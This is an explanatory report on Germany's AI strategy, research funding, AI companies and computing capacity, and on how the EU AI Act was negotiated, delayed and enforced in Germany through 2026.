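# Germany's AI strategy, AI Act enforcement and pursuit of AI sovereignty

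## Federal AI strategy and the research base, 2018 to 2024

Germany's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) is based on a federal strategy from November 2018, the research programmes that grew out of it, and the European Union's AI Act, a regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government wrote the strategy and extended it in December 2020. Olaf Scholz's government, in office from December 2021 to May 2025, kept the strategy without rewriting it. Under his successor, Friedrich Merz, Germany has gained a digital ministry, a law that enforces the AI Act (since 29 July 2026) and an AI safety institute (since August 2026).

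The federation makes most economic law and runs large research programmes, while the 16 federal states, the Länder (singular Land), run universities, schools and police and supervise the media. In a reply to parliament in December 2025, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025) listed universities as a Länder matter and described the big research organisations outside them, such as the Max Planck Society and the Helmholtz Association, as legally independent bodies that both the federation and the Länder finance. A federal research minister can therefore offer to pay for a professorship but cannot create one. This division of powers also makes AI supervision contentious. Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring (2025), reported in *Bayerische KI-Sicherheitsstrategie* that Bavaria had disputed the federation's power to legislate on federal supervision of AI in Land authorities.

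AI sovereignty, a recurring phrase in German debates, means the ability to use and develop AI without a foreign company or government being able to cut it off or dictate its terms. The official definition, which the federal government gave parliament in February 2024, covers technology in general. A state can meet it by holding and developing critical technologies itself or by buying them without "one-sided structural dependence" on other economic regions. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes computing power on a scale that few companies in the world can pay for. Keeping several interchangeable suppliers is much cheaper.

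### The 2018 strategy, its billions and its professors

The ministries for research, economics and labour jointly wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), drawing on a nationwide online consultation. Merkel told t-online that Germany and Europe must become the leaders in AI, a goal the government repeated in *AI*, its English-language page on the strategy. In February 2019, research minister Anja Karliczek promised the Bundestag, the federal parliament, three billion euros by 2025 and 100 new AI professorships, in a speech the government printed as *Zur Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019). The business news service iwd listed further parts of the plan in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019): a national network of at least twelve centres, more advice and funding for company founders, and AI training for people already in work.

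Industry welcomed the professorships but considered the funding too low. Bitkom, the digital industry association, calculated that three billion euros came to 500 million a year, far too little for the importance the government itself claimed for AI. FIfF (2018), an association of computer scientists concerned with the social effects of their field, objected that the government's outline paper of July 2018 did not define AI, so researchers in neighbouring fields could be expected to relabel their work to get the money.

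In December 2020 the cabinet adopted an update to the AI strategy that aimed to strengthen Germany in research, development and application against international competition, and raised the pledge from three to five billion euros by 2025 (Bundesregierung, 2020). In reply to a question from the opposition Christian Democrats, the government reported that by March 2024 budgets had provided 3.5 billion euros in additional money: 500 million each for 2019, 2020 and 2021, plus two billion from the pandemic stimulus package. Ministries had paid out about 1.97 billion and committed another 1.04 billion (Bundesregierung, 2024).

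With 21 months left to run, the government had spent about 39 percent of the headline 5 billion euros. Part of the gap is normal, because research grants pay out over several years and committed money usually gets spent. But 1.5 billion euros had not yet been included in any budget, and about half a billion of the budgeted money was neither spent nor committed.

The federal government told parliament that it invested 1.54 billion euros in AI across the 2022 and 2023 budget years. It could assign 730 million of this to research funding, 209 million to start-ups and smaller firms, 182 million to infrastructure and 28 million to professorships. This total overlaps with the March figure, which covers extra strategy money since 2018, so adding them would count some money twice. AI spending made up about 0.19 percent of the 2023 federal budget.

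Holders of Humboldt professorships, prize chairs for researchers recruited from abroad, met in Aachen in September 2023 and called for Germany to do more on AI. One of them told the newspaper *Die Welt* that AI investment had to rise tenfold. A parliamentary question that raised their call also cited Stanford's AI Index, which put private AI investment in 2022 at 47.3 billion dollars in the United States and 2.3 billion in Germany. The federal government answered that it saw much agreement between the professors' declaration and measures already under way, and that Germany ranked among the top five countries in AI research by publications. That is a fair defence of the research funding, but it has little bearing on the professors' worry about technological dependence, since a country can publish a lot of research and still depend on foreign models.

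The professorships show why FIfF's point about definitions mattered. In September 2020 Karliczek reported that 28 had been filled. Members of parliament cited a press report that 15 of these came from an older federal programme for junior professors, in a question the government answered that November (Bundesregierung, 2020). *KI in Schulen* (Regensburger Nachrichten) later reported 150 additional AI professorships, citing a government answer. Bavaria created 134 of its own, according to Mehring. Germany almost certainly has at least 100 more AI professors than it had in 2018, but it is much harder to say how many of them are due to the federal strategy.

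FAIR Forward, which the state development agency GIZ has run for the development ministry since 2019, supports open AI data and skills in African and Asian partner countries. In Rwanda it worked with Mozilla's Common Voice platform and the Rwandan start-up Digital Umuganda to collect recordings of Kinyarwanda, a language that the big voice assistants did not support. Volunteers recorded themselves reading sentences aloud, and other volunteers checked that each recording matched its text. Speech recognition systems learn from such pairs. The collection passed 2,000 hours, making it one of the largest on the platform. Mozilla waives copyright in the recordings, so developers can keep using them even if the German programme ends. Digital Umuganda also worked on Mbaza, a chatbot that gave Rwandans information about Covid-19.

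### An action plan in place of a new strategy

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, two years after the strategy's last revision. The Scholz government's main response was an AI action plan, which the research ministry presented on 7 November 2023. The ministry intended to invest more than 1.6 billion euros in AI over the legislative term. It described the plan as an early contribution to help the other ministries develop the overall strategy.

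The other ministries never followed with plans of their own. KI Bundesverband, which represents German AI companies, had welcomed the initiative that August in its *KIBV Statement KI Aktionsplan BMBF* (2023). It hoped the ministries would pool money for bottlenecks such as computing infrastructure instead of spreading it over many small measures. By November the association was more critical. Its *Pressemitteilung zur Veröffentlichung des Aktionsplans KI des Bundesministeriums für Bildung und Forschung* (2023) praised the plan as a well-structured stocktaking but called the missing cross-ministry response a central failure of federal AI policy.

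The Bundesregierung gave parliament a list of meetings held between August 2022 and February 2024. Its nine entries included two cabinet retreats and a set of five workshops. Asked why these had not led to an updated strategy, the government replied in *100 Fragen zur bildungs- und forschungspolitischen Bilanz* (2025) that the strategy had always covered 2018 to 2025 and that ministries had concentrated on carrying it out. It pointed to 15 new research funding calls from 2023, company access to public supercomputers, about 100 AI trainers for smaller firms, and a review of German AI that it had commissioned from the OECD, published in June 2024.

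The original timetable cannot be the whole explanation, because the research ministry had presented the action plan as a step towards a revised strategy. The explanation still has some merit, since a government that rewrites its plan every two years may never finish any of it, and new funding calls help a laboratory more than a new strategy document does.

### Advice on rules, and the AI Act's risk classes

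While ministries were distributing money, two bodies worked on what AI should be allowed to do. The Bundestag set up one of them, a commission of inquiry (Enquete-Kommission), in 2018. Its 38 members, half of them members of parliament and half outside experts, met 94 times in full session and in project groups, and published a report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020. Bitkom (2020) called it a lasting reference work.

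The recommendations went to the Länder as well as to the Bundestag and the government. In *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“*, the group on the economy put an AI-specific data base near the top of its list and noted that one Chinese city planned to spend 12.8 billion euros on AI, more than four times the original German pledge. The group on work, education and research found that only 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020. Its provisional summary, *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), favoured restrained legislation, arguing that AI changes too fast and has too many uses for detailed rules. It said lawmakers should set the essential framework and help others set the standards within it. In *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*, Andreas Steier, speaking for the Christian Democrats, summed up the guiding idea as AI that serves people, with opportunity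 and safety in balance.

Agreement is easy at that level of generality, but on more specific points the members attached 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion acknowledged in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that the members had sometimes quarrelled. Because a dissent can concern a single passage, the count is a better measure of how widely members disagreed than of how deeply.

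The Data Ethics Commission, a panel of 16 experts that the federal government appointed in 2018, went further into regulation. Its report of October 2019 sorted algorithmic systems into five levels of "criticality", by the likelihood and severity of harm, with stricter controls at each level. It also wanted the EU to turn the scheme into law. The EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models Germany at first wanted to keep light, has the same basic shape but fewer steps:

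- Prohibited practices include social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools (with medical and safety exceptions), and most live facial recognition by police in public places.
- High-risk systems are allowed under strict duties. They include AI in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible.
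- Transparency duties apply to chatbots, which must make clear that a user is dealing with a machine, and to deepfakes, which need a label.
- Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk and carries almost no new duties.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules, with extra duties for the most powerful. The European Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk, according to the impact assessment that Mehring cited.

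Running the Data Ethics Commission's examples through the AI Act shows how far the two schemes differ.

| Level and potential for harm | What the commission proposed | Example | The same case under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none or negligible | No special rules | A drinks vending machine | Minimal risk |
| 2: some | Transparency duties and later checks | An online shop that varies its prices with demand | Minimal risk |
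| 3: regular or significant | Possible approval before use | Prices set for each individual customer | Minimal risk as a rule; high-risk for life and health insurance |
| 4: serious | Possible live access for the supervisor | Credit scoring by a near-monopolist | High-risk |
| 5: untenable | Full or partial ban | Lethal autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

The German experts were stricter about systems in the middle of the scale and wanted officials to be able to approve them before use. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems in areas such as hiring or credit assess their own compliance, and authorities check afterwards. The European approach is faster and avoids a queue of applications, but a faulty system can be in use before an authority looks at it.

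Since 2021, German law has entitled works councils, which employees elect within a company, to an outside expert whenever they must assess the introduction or use of AI. The German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, argued in its 2023 report on humans and machines that AI should expand what people can do and must never replace human judgement. It applied this test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

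### Where the research happens, and who pays

German AI research has no single centre, partly by choice. The 2018 coalition agreement promised a public AI centre with France, but by July the government spoke only of networking existing centres, according to a question from opposition members printed by the Deutscher Bundestag. The far-right AfD later called for a central AI campus and blamed uncoordinated funding, in a motion covered by the committee report *Jetzt einen zentralen KI-Campus als Leuchtturmprojekt gründen* (2021).

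There is still a case for concentrating research funding. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Ländermaßnahmen* (2026) lists the Länder's AI measures over 32 pages, including a Brandenburg project that predicts how wood changes colour with age. When the Greens asked in 2025 how the federation would overcome the fragmentation of research funding, the federal government referred them to its introductory remarks on who is responsible for what. The best argument against concentration is Tübingen, a university town of about 90,000 people near Stuttgart, where a Land and its partners built one of Europe's strongest AI clusters without waiting for a national plan.

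That cluster is Cyber Valley, founded by partners from science, industry and politics in 2016, two years before the federal strategy. It links the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen with Fraunhofer institutes and companies such as Amazon, and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology joined in 2024. Its scientific core is the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which studies machine learning, computer vision and robotics and runs a doctoral school with the Stuttgart and Tübingen universities. In April 2025, Cyber Valley's partners included 94 start-ups and more than 32 other businesses, according to a reply printed by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament.

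Baden-Württemberg had put over 370 million euros into Cyber Valley by June 2024, when the ELLIS Institute Tübingen opened, the science news service idw (2024) reported. It is the first institute of a European network of machine learning researchers. Most of its funding is private. Software entrepreneur Hans-Werner Hector's foundation is giving 100 million euros over ten years and the Land a further 25 million, according to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*. The institute uses the money to recruit researchers internationally and give them unusual freedom. Its recent hires include Maksym Andriushchenko, whose group works on AI safety and alignment, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. Its scientific director, Bernhard Schölkopf, joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in 2026, Cyber Valley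 (2026) reported.

Munich's main centres of research are two large universities, LMU and the Technical University of Munich (TUM). They jointly host the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which works on the foundations of machine learning, image and language processing, and applications. The federal government and Bavaria both fund it. Hightech Agenda Deutschland describes it as one of six such competence centres in the country. The government announced twelve in 2018, and whether it reached that number depends on whether the smaller service centres and application hubs are counted. A group at LMU developed much of the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI released in 2022. Helmholtz Munich, a health research centre, applies machine learning to biology, for instance to infer what individual cells are doing from their genetic activity.

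Bavaria's science ministry invested about 360 million euros in AI measures at its universities from 2020 to 2025, and the economics ministry invested another 154 million in AI research outside the universities from 2020 to 2024. Mehring gave these figures in answer to a Social Democrat, who also asked how much had gone into AI safety research and how that compared with the one third that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called for. The Bavarian government could not say how much of most of this money had gone to safety research. It had also not steered the 134 new professorships towards safety, because only universities may decide what a chair covers.

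The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit company founded in 1988 with sites in several Länder, works more closely with industry. Its Robotics Innovation Center in Bremen builds autonomous robots for space, underwater work, and search and rescue, and tests them in its own basins and maritime exploration hall. Hightech Agenda Deutschland credits DFKI's close ties with industry for moving research quickly into use.

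Averaged over the years, Baden-Württemberg's contribution to Cyber Valley comes to about 46 million euros annually, and the two Bavarian programmes to about 90 million. As a rough comparison, federal AI research funding for the whole country was about 365 million a year in 2022 and 2023. The federal government is the larger funder overall, and some of its money reaches Tübingen and Munich too. But Baden-Württemberg started Cyber Valley early and kept funding it, and the 134 Bavarian chairs are Land posts.

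The federal government has contributed most clearly by recruiting people. It reported that universities filled 20 Humboldt professorships in AI between 2020 and 2024, at a cost of about 45 million euros up to 2025. Three graduate schools, the Zuse Schools, have supported 420 master's and doctoral students on a budget of about 25 million euros. Some 58 percent of those funded in 2024 were foreign citizens, from 53 countries. A cheaper programme brings researchers working abroad to Germany for short visits. It has supported 537 researchers, at least 23 of whom later took longer-term jobs in the country. The Greens asked how many AI experts leave Germany after training there, but the government has no data on this, so it is unclear whether these programmes bring in more talent than the country loses.

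## German AI companies, computing power and sovereignty, 2019 to 2026

Whether a German ministry or manufacturer can keep using an AI system through a dispute with a foreign government depends on who supplies it. Companies call a great many products "sovereign", so it helps to ask the same four questions about each supplier:

- Who owns it? Owners choose the managers and can sell the company.
- Whose law binds it? A government can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data or stop serving a customer.
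- Who runs the hardware? Whoever operates a data centre can switch it off.
- Can the customer switch? Someone who can move to another supplier within weeks has much less to fear from a bad answer to the other questions.

A supplier can store data in Europe and still be subject to American law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even when the servers are in Frankfurt. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

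### Gaia-X and OpenGPT-X

Economics minister Peter Altmaier presented Gaia-X in October 2019, and France joined the following year. The plan was for a set of common rules, although many people expected a European rival to the clouds of Amazon and Microsoft. Cloud providers would describe their services in a standard form and prove where they keep data and which law applies, so that customers could compare offers and, above all, switch providers more easily.

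The Gaia-X association, founded in Brussels in 2021, has produced technical specifications, labels for cloud services and a system for checking them. Its best-known offshoot is Catena-X, a network through which carmakers and their suppliers exchange data about parts. The association also admitted Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Huawei and Alibaba, and the French cloud company Scaleway left in late 2021 over the influence of the big foreign providers. Admitting them made some sense, because a standard for switching providers is of little use if the providers that customers want to leave ignore it. Gaia-X cannot force anyone to adopt its rules, and its standards do not add computing capacity.

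OpenGPT-X grew out of a Gaia-X funding competition. From 2022 to early 2025, a consortium led by two Fraunhofer institutes worked on a large language model for Europe, with about 14 million euros from the economics ministry. In November 2024 it published Teuken-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The consortium had trained it from scratch on all 24 official EU languages, and about half of the training text was not English. The researchers also built their own tokeniser, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. Tokenisers made for English split German or Hungarian words into more pieces, which makes answers in those languages slower and more expensive.

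Anyone can download Teuken and run it on their own machines, and one version allows commercial use. It does well on all four questions. But it was much smaller than Meta's largest free model at the time, which had 405 billion parameters. A successor project, SOOFI, aims for about 100 billion. Public projects on this budget could produce a sovereign model, but not a highly capable one.

### Aleph Alpha and the merger with Cohere

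Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple researcher, and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. Its Luminous language models, on sale from 2022, worked in five European languages, and the largest had about 70 billion parameters. Aleph Alpha could also show which passages of a text had most influenced an answer, which appealed to public authorities that must justify their decisions. The city of Heidelberg used Luminous for a chatbot that answered residents' questions.

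In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than 500 million dollars, with backers including Bosch, SAP and Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. German press reports later put the equity (money paid for shares) at only about 110 million euros. Most of the rest was research funding from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, and some was commitments to place orders. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) put the venture capital that Aleph Alpha had raised at about 126 million dollars. By either estimate, equity made up roughly a quarter of the announced sum, though research grants also pay for salaries and chips. By comparison, the French start-up Mistral, founded in 2023, raised 385 million euros that December.

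Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was below one million euros, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026). In August 2024 the company launched PhariaAI, software that helps companies and authorities build AI applications and run them under their own control. Andrulis told Bloomberg soon afterwards that a European language model was not enough of a business on its own. This reasoning seems sound, because Meta was giving away models that had cost far more to train than Aleph Alpha had ever raised, and customers who cared about control could run those models on their own servers.

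Despite the change of course, Andrulis had to step down as chief executive in October 2025, and Aleph Alpha cut about 50 jobs in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, announced in Berlin that they would merge. Karsten Wildberger, who heads the new federal digital ministry (BMDS), and Evan Solomon, his Canadian counterpart, attended. Their governments had launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February (Government of Canada, 2026). Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, described the merger to Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) as "bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere."

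The terms support that description. Mukherjee and Pasquini, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent. The Financial Times put the combined company's value at around 20 billion dollars, which would make Aleph Alpha's share worth about two billion. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* gave Aleph Alpha's value after its 2023 funding round as about three billion. Its owners apparently accepted a substantial markdown. But Aleph Alpha had few sales, and Cohere had revenue of 240 million dollars in 2025, so a tenth of the combined company may still be a good price.

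Schwarz Group promised 500 million euros, or about 600 million dollars, for Cohere's next funding round. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the joint announcement on the website of Schwarz Digits, the group's IT division, called the money "structured financing". That term can cover loans or specially protected shares as well as ordinary equity. The announcement gave no breakdown, which is worth checking after the 2023 round.

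Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the final agreement on 16 September 2026. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* reported that the April plan called for a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany. By September, Cohere was promising headquarters in both Berlin and Toronto, a research centre in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 employees in total. Two Germans are to join the top management: Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer as chief operating officer and Weinbach as chief research officer.

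Cohere (2026) also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". The strength of such safeguards depends on who can enforce them. A German veto over a later sale of the company would be a much stronger protection than a promise to consult. In April, heise online's *AI Collaboration* reported assurances from all sides that European wishes on sovereignty would count, but no standardised rules for this.

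According to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), the deal still needed final regulatory approvals when the companies signed it and was expected to close later in the year. At the end of October, the news agency dpa (2026) already called Cohere a Canadian-German company but reported no approval, so the merger is best treated as signed but not yet completed. Aleph Alpha continued to release models under its own name. In early October it published Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

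#### A sovereign supplier gained, or a German one lost?

Wildberger justified the merger by saying that Germany needs a different path from America's, "through partnerships" (The Star, *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*, 2026). Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, argued in *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech* that no single country outside the two AI superpowers can afford to build its own model, so democracies should share a few champions. Fortune (2026) described the deal as part of a wider movement of "middle powers", from France to South Korea, that want alternatives to American and Chinese systems. Germany gets access to a larger research team, a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, and some of the top jobs.

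Critics see Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere as the sale of a national asset. The investor newsletter hightechinvesting, in *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, called the word "merger" misleading and described the deal as staged industrial policy. heise online wrote that the Canadians would clearly be in charge. The Canadian publication The Logic described the merger as Cohere's way into Europe, giving it staff in Germany and a prominent ally in Schwarz Group.

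The October funding round gives the critics a further argument. *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value* (Dina, 2026) reports that Canada's government agreed to invest up to 1.14 billion dollars in Cohere, almost twice Schwarz Group's commitment. Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and put about 1.2 billion dollars into computing infrastructure there by 2030. The German government was not among the investors Dina named. The Next Web reported that it was to be an important customer, but that role would give it influence only while its contracts lasted.

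Ownership moves abroad to Cohere's existing shareholders, who include the American chipmaker Nvidia. The parent company is subject to Canadian law, and an American court might also claim jurisdiction over it because Cohere does business in the United States. The German operation remains bound by German and EU law.

The hardware arrangements are better for sovereignty. Cohere runs no data centres of its own and intends to use those of local companies such as Deutsche Telekom. Its main German partner will be STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud. Customers can also install the models on their own servers, including ones without an internet connection. If Cohere or a foreign government cut off such a customer, the customer would lose updates and support, and perhaps the licence, but the system would not stop working immediately.

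Cohere is one of several suppliers Germany could use. France and Germany have agreed with Mistral and the software company SAP to bring AI into public administration, and the partners planned to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026 and put selected applications into use between 2026 and 2030, according to BMDS. If ministries build their systems so that a Mistral model can replace a Cohere one, Germany meets its official definition of sovereignty, which requires only that it avoid one-sided dependence. The nationality of a supplier's owners will matter a great deal if ministries tie their systems to that supplier alone.

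Cohere's 2026 deal with Aleph Alpha is a takeover, as critics say, and it leaves Germany with less control over the company. But Germany had already lost its main contender for a frontier model in 2024, when Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build one. Without the deal, Aleph Alpha would realistically have remained a small software company that depended heavily on one retail group.

### DeepL, Black Forest Labs and Helsing

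German AI companies have done better where they did not have to match the biggest general-purpose models. DeepL, based in Cologne, has sold machine translation since 2017. In May 2024, when it had more than 100,000 business customers, it raised 300 million dollars at a valuation of two billion. A translation model needs far less computing power than a frontier model, and a company with manuals to translate will pay for quality it can measure. The risk for DeepL is that general-purpose chatbots now translate well too.

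Several members of the Munich group behind Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg in 2024. Its FLUX models generate and edit images. In December 2025 the company raised another 300 million dollars at a valuation of 3.25 billion dollars. That round was more than twice the total venture capital that Deutscher reported for Aleph Alpha. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Meta would pay Black Forest Labs 140 million dollars over two years.

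Neither DeepL nor Black Forest Labs is purely German by the four questions. American venture capital firms hold stakes in both, and the licences for FLUX name Black Forest Labs Inc., a US corporation. DeepL installed a large Nvidia cluster in a Swedish data centre in 2025. But switching is easy. A company that loses access to DeepL can use another translation service the next day, and Black Forest Labs lets anyone download some of its models. Few authorities would be in serious trouble without an image generator, so these companies matter more for Germany's economy than for its independence.

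Helsing, a Munich defence company founded in 2021 that makes AI software and drones, raised 600 million euros in June 2025 at a reported valuation of about 12 billion.

### Computing capacity, running and planned

Announcements about German data centres tend to mix machines that exist with machines that may exist in 2028.

| Project | Scale | Owner or operator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich | About 24,000 Nvidia chips, about 16 megawatts | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, with the Jülich research centre as operator | Running; opened September 2025 |
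| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | About 10,000 Nvidia chips | Deutsche Telekom | Running; opened February 2026 |
| Lübbenau, Brandenburg | Up to 100,000 AI chips, 200 megawatts | Schwarz Group | Under construction; first stage due by the end of 2027 |
| German bids for an EU AI gigafactory | About 100,000 AI chips per site in the EU's plan | Company groups, including Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Group and the cloud company Ionos | Proposed |

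JUPITER was Europe's first exascale computer, able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. It cost about 500 million euros including six years of operation, and the EU paid half. Researchers apply for time on it, and start-ups and smaller firms can get access through an attached support centre. AI projects share the machine with climate models and physics simulations, so no model developer can use its full capacity for long.

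Deutsche Telekom and its partners put about one billion euros into the Munich site, which rents out computing power to industry. SOOFI planned to train its model there on more than 1,000 of the chips. Schwarz Group intends to spend much more, 11 billion euros, on its Lübbenau site, partly to run its own supermarkets' systems and partly to sell capacity through STACKIT. Lübbenau would do better than an American cloud on ownership, law and hardware, because the group owns the site and is under German law. The EU's plan for gigafactories, very large data centres for training AI, would give public support to up to five sites across the Union, so most bidders will lose.

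Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the largest AI data centre in operation, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in the United States, has 946 megawatts of IT power. JUPITER's 16 megawatts are less than two percent of that. Lübbenau would reach about a fifth when complete, and probably less, because its 200 megawatts are the capacity of the grid connection, which also has to supply the cooling.

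The gap matters most for training. Nobody will train a model on JUPITER or in Munich that competes with the American leaders. Running an existing model for a ministry or an engineering company takes far less computing power, and 10,000 modern chips are a lot for that purpose. On current plans, German computing capacity suits a policy of running models that others have trained, or training specialised ones, better than one of owning a frontier model.

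Both operating sites also depend on Nvidia, which designs its chips in California and has them made mostly in Taiwan. German ownership of a data centre does not remove this dependence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including several EU members. Germany was exempt, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, but the episode showed that the US government can decide how many chips a European country gets. Under an export ban, the chips already in Jülich and Munich would keep working, but the sites could not expand and their machines would be obsolete within a few years.

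Federal chip subsidies have done little about this so far. Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg in July 2025, before receiving any of the 9.9 billion euros the federal government had offered. ESMC, a joint venture of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, is building a plant in Dresden with up to five billion euros in state aid, but it will make chips for cars and industrial equipment, not the advanced processors used to train AI models.

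## Germany and the EU AI Act, from negotiation to enforcement

### The 2023 paper on foundation models

In November 2023, about three weeks before the EU institutions agreed on the AI Act, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build into their products. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of these models, but the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, documents that describe how a model works, what it can do and its limits. The EU would impose no penalties at first but could introduce them later if developers broke the codes.

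The governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. The same language model can draft a birthday card or rank job applicants, and the Act already set strict duties for ranking applicants. Regulating the model as well would impose costs on developers regardless of how customers used it, and Europe's few developers could afford those costs less easily than OpenAI or Google. Aleph Alpha had lobbied the German government for light rules.

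Parliament's negotiators answered that a law covering only applications would make companies responsible for faults in other companies' models, even though they cannot inspect the training data or repair the model. This was the stronger argument, particularly for Germany, where far more companies build on models than train them.

The December 2023 deal made the duties binding. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give customers the information they need to build on it safely, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The deal kept a role for codes of practice, but only as a way for providers to show that they meet these legal duties. Germany voted for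 the text in February 2024.

Only the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, as the German government noted in its bill to implement the Act, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag, 2026). A German authority cannot fine OpenAI or Mistral for how they train a model, but it can act against a company that sells hiring software built on one.

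### The digital omnibus

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The technical standards for complying with them were running late. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, Germany and France called for a 12-month postponement. The next day the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

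In 2026, Parliament and member states agreed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI. The rules for hiring, credit scoring, policing and similar uses now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for high-risk AI in products from 2 August 2028. The Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, stayed in force.

Chancellor Merz also wanted industrial AI exempted from the Act. German manufacturers complained that they would have to prove the same machine safe under two sets of rules. The omnibus met this demand only for machinery. Makers of AI-controlled machines now follow the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission can add safety requirements for AI. Medical devices, toys and lifts remain under the AI Act. The Bundestag's digital committee then adapted the German bill by taking machinery off its list of AI Act products, but let machinery inspectors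 ask the same experts for help, according to the committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

Berlin thus got a longer delay for hiring and credit software than it had asked for, and a narrower exemption for industry. The delay is easy to defend where standards are missing, since companies cannot follow standards that have not been written. But it means job applicants and borrowers wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. The Bundestag recorded that the Greens and the Left supported a motion in committee demanding that the EU not loosen the Act at all, while the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and AfD voted it down.

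### A law almost a year late

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Scholz's ministries had a first draft of a bill in December 2024, but his coalition had collapsed the month before and the draft never reached the cabinet. BMDS started again after the election and published its own draft in September 2025, after the deadline. In February 2026 the cabinet approved a bill with a new clause that left AI in Land authorities to the Länder. Bavaria had disputed the federation's powers on this point.

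The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026. In committee, the two governing parties had voted for it, the AfD and the Greens had voted against it, and the Left had abstained. Industry was relieved to know at last who was responsible for what. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), board member Susanne Dehmel called the law good news for every company that develops or uses AI. The law was on the agenda of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments, on 10 July, according to the Hamburger Senat (2026). It took effect on 29 July, 361 days after the EU deadline.

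The delay mattered most for the bans. For almost 18 months, practices such as social scoring were illegal in Germany, but no German authority was responsible for enforcing the bans.

### Who supervises what

The law, called KI-MIG for short, creates almost no new duties for companies because the AI Act applies directly. It mainly names the market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply with the Act and can order fixes or fines. Under Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms, energy, post and rail, is responsible for every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. Six cases show how the exceptions work.

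| Case | Authority | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| A private firm's hiring software | Bundesnetzagentur | No exception covers hiring |
| A bank's credit scoring | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor | The bank's own hiring software goes to the Bundesnetzagentur |
| A medical device with AI | The authority that already inspects medical devices, usually a Land one | It judges the device and its AI together |
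| Face recognition by the federal police | An independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | It checks the system, not whether a particular search was lawful |
| Face recognition by a Land police force | An authority that the Land chooses | EU law requires it to be as independent as the federal chamber |
| A newspaper's AI tool for producing articles | A media authority under Land law | This covers journalism and advertising, not the publisher's hiring |

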